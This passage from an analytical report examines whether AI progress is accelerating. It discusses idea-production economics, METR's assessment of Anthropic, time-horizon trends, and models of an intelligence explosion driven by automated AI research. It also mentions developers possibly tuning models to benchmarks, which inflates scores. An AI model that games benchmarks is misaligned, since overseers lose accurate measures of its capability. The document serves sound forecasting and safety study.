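β has dropped out of the formula. It affects how fast the technology was growing before the freeze, but the proportion of that speed lost depends on λ and on how fast effort had been rising. A field that has relied on very rapid growth in effort has the most to lose. AI may well be such a field, given how fast training compute has grown, although compute is only one part of research effort.

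None of this makes a slowdown more likely than an acceleration. If research effort starts to grow faster, perhaps because AI systems do some of the work, progress speeds up even though each new idea takes more effort than the last.

### Did Bloom and colleagues measure the right things?

Researchers dispute what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea improves a technology by a fixed percentage. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, instead calculates research productivity as if each idea added a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times the research effort, so by that measure productivity rose about 64,000-fold. The paper also objects that the definition changes between fields. The medical cases count years of life saved, while the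 crop cases use percentage growth even though yields rose in roughly a straight line.

The criticism makes it hard to compare medicine with chips, and Bloom and colleagues accept that a title asking about exponential growth would have been more accurate. The criticism matters less to a planner who wants to know how much effort it takes to keep a trend going, because under either definition, keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. The same choice of scale arises with time horizons, whose growth looks explosive in hours but steady in doublings.

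Research effort is hard to measure too. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in chips fell by a factor of between 8 and 352, depending on which firms and spending they include. The largest figures come from counting only Intel, or Intel and its rival AMD. These are a poor guide to the whole industry, because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971 and grew enormously afterwards. The 8-fold figure gives less weight to firms whose patents were mostly in other fields, which seems reasonable, but even that may be too high if the data miss firms that were active early on. Still, productivity fell substantially in every version.

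### Have ideas or growth become harder to find?

A more fundamental challenge is that we may not be able to learn much about ideas from flat economic growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) separately examines how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. It uses patents to count ideas, and matches US patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers from 1977 onwards.

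Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over the period. Firms' patenting also became more responsive to their research spending. A firm that spent 10% more on research obtained about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. The pattern was similar for patents that later inventors cited frequently. Earlier studies found that patents per dollar fell, but many used only companies listed on the stock market. Fort and colleagues find the same fall among listed firms, which account for a shrinking share of patents.

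The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker didn't weaken either. The growth that patents didn't explain declined, especially after 2002. The study doesn't identify the cause. Firms may now gain less from each other's ideas, or changes in regulation and competition may hold them back. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) also finds that research became more productive for US manufacturers between 1976 and 2018. It concludes that research must be going out of date faster and that rivalry between firms has risen sharply. That could explain why research pays off for each firm while growth across the economy stays flat.

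Fort and colleagues' case against Bloom and colleagues is weaker than their title suggests. Patents cover only some ideas, and the estimates don't show that extra research caused the extra patents. More patents per dollar is also compatible with ideas slowly getting harder to find. In the idea-production law with λ at 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), which rises with the stock of ideas, *A*, whenever β is below 1. So if a patent is a fair unit for *A*, more patents per dollar is evidence against the high β of 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy, but not against a low positive β such as the 0.2 they find for chips.

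The dispute matters for what AI could do to the economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from Goldschlag's think tank, the Economic Innovation Group, points out that adding researchers, including artificial ones, is the right remedy if low output per researcher is the main constraint, but would help less if the constraint lies between ideas and growth. A safety organization that tests models can mostly ignore this, because it cares about how research turns into capability. An organization that advises a labour ministry needs to consider it, since better models might take a long time to affect output or jobs.

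### Costlier ideas and explosive growth

Some models predict that AI could set off explosive economic growth even though ideas get harder to find. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether world output could grow by more than 30% in a year, about ten times the usual rate. Their model accounts for ideas getting harder to find, using a value of 0.32 for *r* based on Bloom and colleagues' work.

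If AI can do nearly all the work people do, firms can build workers as they build machines, and an economy that doubles its output can double its investment in both production and research. Twice as many machines and AI workers should produce about twice as much, since the economy could simply copy every factory and office. Doubling research effort also eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Output therefore rises about 2.5-fold, so investment can more than double again. This is the hyperbolic growth of the long-run models. It still occurs if copying factories is less effective, as long as doubling them raises output by at least 60%.

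Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a case with no new ideas. If the economy invests 20% of its output, growth could still exceed 30% a year, provided an AI worker costs no more than about $15,000 to build. That was roughly their estimate of the cost at 2023 hardware prices, so a higher estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain would have ruled out explosive growth at those prices.

They consider nine arguments against explosive growth and find none decisive. For example, they think regulation could delay such growth but is unlikely to prevent it, because governments would have strong economic and military reasons to let AI spread. They take more seriously shortages of energy and land, and doubts about how fast automation will happen. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against much confidence in that figure.

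The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is therefore a weak reason to rule out explosive growth once AI can replace most workers. But as with Roodman's curve, the result applies only once such AI exists, so it is no reason to expect faster AI progress over the next three years.

### The historical critique

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that confident predictions of an AI transformation depend heavily on beliefs about history, which technical expertise can't settle. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and distinguish people who think a transformation is inevitable from those who think it merely likely. As early as the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal extraction to technology and then to thought, and expected progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025.

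The inventor Ray Kurzweil offers a more careful version. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one takes over each time, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. This leaves out the effort required. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy already include every new technology that replaced an old one, and growth still needed 23 times the research effort. New technologies may well keep replacing old ones, but only if research effort keeps increasing.

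Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in a coming transformation can reinforce itself, because companies and governments race to get there first if they expect it to happen. Under the idea-production law, their investment could raise research effort, which would speed up progress and seem to confirm the belief. The reverse could happen if investors lose confidence and research effort stops growing. The critique is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who calls acceleration inevitable, but it gives no probability for slowdown. It also applies to the claim that AI must slow down because ideas always get harder to find, since that too is a belief about history.

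### Using the wrong average

The most common mistake with this evidence is to apply the economy-wide average to a single young field. Using the law with the economy's β of 3.4, a forecaster in 1971 who correctly expected research effort on chips to grow by 6.8% a year would have predicted that chip density would grow by 2% a year. At that rate, density would have doubled little more than once by 2014, but it actually doubled more than 21 times.

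Research productivity in chips fell quickly, by 6.8% a year, because chip technology improved so much. That is slightly faster than the 5.3% decline in the economy as a whole, which makes it easy to mistake chips for the harder field. Each doubling of chip density raised the effort needed to keep up the pace by about 15%, while each doubling of the economy's productivity raised it more than tenfold. Even the most extreme count of chip research, using only Intel and AMD, gives a β of about 0.4.

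An organization can check a forecast for this mistake by finding out which field its β came from and whether that value reproduces the recent past of the field being forecast. This requires knowing how fast the technology improved and how fast research effort grew over the same years. With λ at 1, dividing the growth rate of effort by the growth rate of the technology gives the field's own β. It helps to calculate this for two separate periods. As Fort and colleagues point out, someone who can choose a new β for each period and industry can fit any history, so a value that changes a lot between periods is a poor guide to the next one. β may be especially unstable in a young field, as it was in cancer research.

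Bloom and colleagues have no estimate for AI research, and applying their method to it would probably underestimate β. The method measures research effort by dividing spending by wages. AI developers spend heavily on computing, which gets cheaper while wages rise, so their real research effort is probably growing faster than this measure would show.

Two colleagues in the invented organization might disagree about the chance of a slowdown while both relying on a figure for the whole US economy, where research productivity has halved every 13 years as research effort grew by about 4% a year. One might cite that figure to argue for a 70% chance of slowdown. The other might reply that productivity would fall by only 15% over a three-year grant, too little to worry about. If effort in AI has been growing ten times as fast, research productivity there could be falling far faster than either of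 them thinks, even while progress stays steady.

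## Measuring how fast AI is progressing now

Three publications from November 2026 give more direct evidence about whether AI progress is speeding up now, which economic history and the cost of ideas don't show. METR assessed the pace of improvement at Anthropic and updated its time horizons, and OpenAI reported how many research tasks its agents finish without help. All three publications show fast progress. Whether the pace is rising is harder to establish, and the answer depends a good deal on how the analyst draws the trend.

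### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

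Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
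| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgment concerns well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph, and in that version the recent trend is about 29 points a year. The earlier rate must then have been about 15 points a year.

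METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Suppose, hypothetically, that the best model in the world scored 150 a year ago, Anthropic's best scored 145, and Anthropic now leads with 170. Anthropic gained 25 points, but the frontier gained only 20. An organization concerned with the most capable models from any developer should therefore start from the all-developer figure.

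METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without it. Cotra argues that researchers themselves would have to be working far more than twice as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them, since two of the eleven researchers METR quotes named it as a leading cause, by dprkay's count.

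Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle whether the figure is right.

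I would not dismiss the overall figure of 2 on that account.

The people who saw the hidden evidence settled on a number slightly above the public measurement, and they had not expected much acceleration beforehand, according to Mowshowitz. But their number is an informed opinion, whereas 1.4 and 1.9 are measurements, so a planner should record it separately.

Companies can also mislead by rounding. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both statements were true, but many readers of the public one would have guessed a figure nearer 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed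 that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How to estimate a change of trend

A figure such as 1.9 is one slope divided by another. The usual steps are:

1. Choose a measure and a scale, and give each model a date.
2. Decide which models count, often only those that set a record. One of the four data treatments in Epoch AI's test for acceleration draws a line from each record to the next. Holding the score flat between records can make more frequent releases look like faster progress.
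3. Fit a straight line, score = a + b × t, where *t* is time.
4. Fit a line that bends at some date *T*: score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T). The slope is *b* before the bend and b + c after it, so the speed-up is (b + c)/b.
5. Try different dates for *T* and keep the one with the smallest squared errors.
6. Check that the bend is worth having. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so analysts penalize extra parameters. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n), for *n* data points and *k* parameters. The lowest score wins.
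7. Repeat the fit on resampled data to see how much the speed-up varies.

These steps can go wrong even with perfect data. For example, a hypothetical index might gain exactly 4 points every quarter, plus an extra 10 points in quarter 5.

| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 130 | 134 | 138 |
| Best bent line | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 119 | 126 | 133 | 140 |

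If the fitted line can bend only at a release, the best fit bends at quarter 3, where the slope rises from 4 to 7. This looks like a 1.75-fold acceleration, although the underlying pace never changed. The bent line also has a lower, and so better, BIC than the straight line (18.9 against 19.4). A line with a jump fits perfectly with no change of slope, but an analyst using BIC will find it only by including it in the comparison.

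The bent line is never off by more than 4 points, and real scores are uncertain by about the same amount. For example, the interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4 in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

### One jump or a faster pace?

This problem arises with Anthropic's own models. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analyzes that jump, suggests that Anthropic may have used more training compute than its trend implied, in which case later progress could slow again as compute returned to trend.

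Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Mythos and no change of pace. That is much harder to argue once METR's graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which also raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change of slope, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster pace began ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model. A jump could therefore account for some of the 1.9, but these fits still show a substantial acceleration.

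The sample is also smaller than it looks. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay infers that they are versions of the same models and would add little information. dprkay also acknowledges that the whole pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

A break in a fitted trend needn't correspond to any event. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a method that looks for a single break, and notes that real accelerations may be more continuous. Fitting two lines to a gradual acceleration will still produce a break date, and people will then look for an event that month to explain it.

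The measured speed-up depends on the baseline, and METR's begins in March 2024, just before the industry-wide acceleration that Epoch AI dates to that April. If that speed-up of 90% and METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 are both right, the industry is now improving about 2.7 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023. But the earlier acceleration has another possible explanation, which is that the pace changed when a new kind of model arrived and was steady afterwards. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, advance in a straight line at 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Older scores are of little help in choosing between these explanations, since Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

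Tuning models to benchmarks can also make progress appear to accelerate, if the tuning increases over time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores relative to independent tests. Even without such tuning, scores can overstate how useful a model is. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

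### The trend in time horizons

METR's time horizons don't depend on one company's index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR also added more open-ended tasks, and the results were weaker. When it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects these results to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. The method works well when a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is unclear or slow to confirm,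 as when a researcher chooses a new direction. A safety organization whose work is mostly of this kind shouldn't assume that AI will speed it up as fast as the 3.6-month figure suggests.

Earlier estimates of the doubling time make a confusing series:

| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 days |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days |
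| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | latest trend | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

The first estimate comes from Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, and the second from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The January figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The 110-day figure looks like a large acceleration compared with 196 days but a slowdown compared with 89.

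Neither comparison is reliable, because METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January. That revision helped shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Joining the old horizons to the new ones is misleading in the same way. In early 2026, a 12-hour estimate made Cotra's forecast look too low. Going from 12 hours to 27 in about nine months would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, a sharp slowdown. Working backwards from 27 hours at METR's reported pace gives about 5 hours for early 2026, close to the bottom of the old estimate's very wide interval. Perhaps the 12-hour estimate was too high, or the new tasks are harder for models than old ones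 of the same length.

The interval was so wide because the old task set was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. Few tasks were left that could distinguish between the strongest models, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. With so little data, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, enough to make a year containing three doublings look about a tenth slower. On a test scored in percentages, saturation instead hides an acceleration, since no model can score above 100%.

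### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's figures come from work that its researchers actually hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish a task without human help, sorted by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
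|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so their time horizon on this work must have more than doubled in seven months. Fitting a curve like METR's to the four numbers gives a doubling time of about three and a half months and an October horizon of between two and three hours. The doubling time is close to METR's 3.6 months, although with only four numbers the match could be luck. The horizon is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, presumably because everyday research tasks depend more on unwritten context. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

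These numbers give a rate of progress, but measuring a change in that rate takes data from at least three dates. The tasks may also have changed. The success rate understates progress if researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, and overstates it if they learn to pick tasks the agents do well. Higher spending could explain some of the gain too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users now run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs.

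### Reading a new speed estimate

Planners usually see these estimates in headlines. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, describes Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. Before an organization changes a plan because of a number like that, someone should spend half an hour on five questions.

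1. Which measure is it? Twice as many index points a year is a different claim from a doubling time half as long, or from twice as many tasks completed.
2. Which baseline period? "A year ago" in the headline stands for the 19 months up to October 2025. If moving the start by six months changes the answer a lot, the estimate can't carry much weight.
3. Which developers? A figure for one company may include catching up.
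4. What interval? The statistical interval assumes that the analyst chose the right method, so the range across methods matters too. If either range comes close to 1, steady progress remains a live possibility.
5. What was withheld? If the conclusion depends on hidden evidence, treat it as the opinion of the people who saw that evidence, and ask how good their judgment has been.

The hypothetical organization could keep the answers in a shared log, with one line per estimate. Its entry for METR's assessment might read: "AECI points per year, October 2025 to October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025: 1.9 times for Anthropic (1.5 to 2.8; 1.1 to 2.9 by other methods), 1.4 times for all developers. Most of the key evidence is redacted."

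## Judging whether automated research will keep raising the speed

If AI caused most of the speedup in Anthropic's progress, as METR thinks, progress could continue at this faster pace, or each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Researchers call the second case an intelligence explosion when years of progress happen in months. The idea-production law offers a simple test for this, but the result depends on a number whose published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

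### Putting AI into the law

In the law, a technology's growth rate is α × S^λ × A^(−β), where *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of the technology. Human researchers don't multiply when the technology improves, but AI researchers can. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and let *A* measure how much work the software gets out of each chip. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* doubles too. Replacing *S* with *A* gives

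growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. It slows if *r* is below 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how fast progress could accelerate. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages from three fields of AI. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start, so work that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

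That timing is less certain than the direction. The exponents come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI. They warn that the data can't determine λ and β separately, and that a λ above 1 is unrealistic because it means doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They hope the ratio, *r*, is more reliable. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents. If both are halved, *r* stays at 1.39 and the tenfold speed-up takes 32 months.

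### Compute as a second input

Researchers also need chips to run experiments. A common way to include them is

S = C^(1 − a) × L^a

where *C* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *a* is labour's exponent. If *C* stays fixed while *L* grows in proportion to *A*, effort grows only as A^a, and progress accelerates only if a × r is above 1. With *a* at one half, an *r* of 1.6 falls to 0.8, which turns acceleration into slowdown. The table shows the difference for invented values (λ = 0.8, β = 0.5, and a first doubling that takes six months).

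| Doubling of the software level | Labour is the only input | Half the weight on fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 4.9 months | 6.4 months |
| 5th | 2.6 months | 7.9 months |
| 10th | 0.9 months | 11.2 months |

Ho and Whitfill think one half may be too high an exponent for labour. In a competitive market, an input's exponent should roughly equal its share of spending, and they guess that compute makes up about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. Labour's exponent would then be one third, which would lower all their estimates of *r* to below 1.

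### Why the experts disagree about *r*

When *r* is near 1, a small error in it changes which trajectory the model predicts, whereas errors in most forecast inputs only make the answer a bit larger or smaller. Figures for other fields don't help much in estimating *r* for AI, since they range from about 0.3 for the US economy to about 5 for chips. Recent estimates for AI and related software are closer together, but some are above 1 and others below.

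| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The vision and language figures come from Ho and Whitfill and have 90% intervals. The other two come from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and have 95% intervals. None of these figures includes the cut for fixed compute.

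The language-model figure, which seems to favor acceleration most, measures research effort by the number of published papers. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring it by staff and compute at OpenAI. The growth rates of both imply that effort there rose about threefold a year, as did software efficiency, which gives an *r* of roughly 0.95, half the paper-based figure. Neither measure is right, because each omits work that contributed to the result. The OpenAI measure leaves out university research whose ideas OpenAI's researchers use, and the paper count leaves out computer vision research that language models borrow from.

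The output is just as hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency that include 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold. Using the 10-fold figure with the same growth in effort raises *r* from 0.95 to 2. Most estimates also measure the compute needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one.

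Tadepalli uses running costs and separates two kinds of progress that a single *A* combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Both therefore have to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines the outcome. Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45, well above 1, and the return on efficiency at 1.07. Both improved fast enough in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, which is sensible because the result depends so heavily on one input, the speed of efficiency gains. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced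 a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

The model also leaves out compute for experiments. Its 1.07 comes from dividing growth in efficiency by growth in staff alone. Dividing instead by the higher growth rate that Ho and Whitfill's figures imply for staff and compute together would give about 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues test the whole loop at once. They estimate that acceleration can sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been 9% per point. If models gain 15 points in a year, research productivity would have to rise about eightfold to meet the threshold, but at 9% per point it would rise 3.6-fold. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but has been getting stronger.

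### How far can labour replace compute?

The formula with exponents has a convenient feature that may be false: enough labour can always make up for fixed compute. Economists also use a more general version,

S = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is below zero, even unlimited labour can raise effort only by a factor of ½^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32. Tom Davidson of Forethought uses this case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, and puts the ceiling at about 30. For ρ = −0.5 it is 4, and for ρ = −1 only 2. Someone who says that compute will be a bottleneck could mean any of these, and a ceiling of 30 would leave room for an enormous speed-up first.

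The best-known attempt to measure this produced two opposite results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The elasticity is above 1 if labour can make up for fixed compute, and 0 if extra labour is useless without more compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which, taken at face value, gives an elasticity of 2.58.

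But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the latest model became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of about zero. In that case, self-sustaining acceleration would require new ideas to get easier to find. Better algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the frontier model by the same proportion.

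The data aren't enough to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute at every company. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

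### Cotra's inference from the November evidence

Cotra works backward in three steps, from an assumed doubling of overall progress to how much AI must be helping researchers.

The first separates software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to provide all the extra progress. If software used to supply half of progress, as Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes, software progress must run three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If software used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

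To get from software progress to labour, Cotra assumes the formula with exponents and treats labour and experiment compute as equally important. If compute is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software progress, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, if effort normally has to grow about threefold a year, software progress at twice the old pace needs effort to grow at twice that rate. After six months, the initial fourfold labour uplift would have to be about 13-fold. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed today is about tenfold.

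Cotra compares this speedup to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues who duplicate work and wait for each other. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and a survey can't show whether the extra work led to better models.

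The answer changes a good deal if one assumption fails. The table shows the uplift needed at the start, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Assumption | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 4 to 9 |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, the figure for all developers | about 3 |
| Experiment compute is also at twice its old trend | 2 to 4.5 |
| Labour's exponent is two thirds | 3 to 5 |
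| Labour's exponent is one third | 8 to 27 |
| Researchers duplicate some work (λ = 0.8) | 6 to 16 |
| Fixed compute limits total effort to 4 times its old level | 6 to 42 |

If the measured speed-up were smaller, or other inputs had grown faster, AI would have had to contribute less. If progress depended more on compute, researchers would have needed more help from AI to double the pace. With a ceiling of 2 on total effort, no amount of labour could have made software progress 2.5 times as fast. Anyone who believes in a ceiling that low has to reject either the measurement or the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up.

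The inference is also weaker evidence about the future than a tenfold uplift might suggest. If the uplift rose from nothing to tenfold while Anthropic's index gained about 29 points, each point added roughly 8%, which is close to Cunningham and colleagues' 9% and well short of their threshold of 15%. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's index isn't identical to the public one and recent points may have added more than earlier ones. But AI could be helping researchers this much even if the loop can't sustain an acceleration.

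Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw a bolder conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributing a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Unless someone deliberately slows development, all of them now expect AI in 2027 that companies would choose over their entire human research staff. One of their simple models reaches that date by extending the recent pace without further acceleration, so their early date is only partly a prediction that progress will keep speeding up.

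### Davidson's three links

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three links that can be judged separately. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of the three links, and the acceleration fades if that product is below 1. One weak link can therefore be enough to make it fade, even if another is strong. For example, invented strengths of 2, 0.4 and 1.1 give a product of 0.88.

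Davidson's view changed most on the first link, from capability to labour. AI seems to have multiplied research labour while index scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. Davidson had expected a gain of that size to add much less labour.

The evidence only slightly changed Davidson's view of the second link, from labour to total effort. The pace doubled without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. It doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. In a draft six days earlier, Davidson had written that the evidence ruled out strong bottleneck views. The softer wording seems right, because a twofold speed-up can't show whether compute would limit the speed-up to fivefold.

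Davidson slightly raised his estimate for the third link, from effort to capability. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, so some progress may have become easier to make. Someone who accepts that progress doubled but doubts that AI supplied much labour has to explain the doubling by faster hiring, more experiment compute, or each unit of effort achieving more than before. That last explanation would strengthen the third link.

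Davidson concludes that self-feeding acceleration has become more likely but could still go either way. Lifland and colleagues are more confident that it will happen. Davidson's position is easier to defend on the public evidence, because the link that improved most was never the main reason for doubt, and the November data show little about what happens when AI labour grows another tenfold on the same chips.

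### Experiments, scale and judgment

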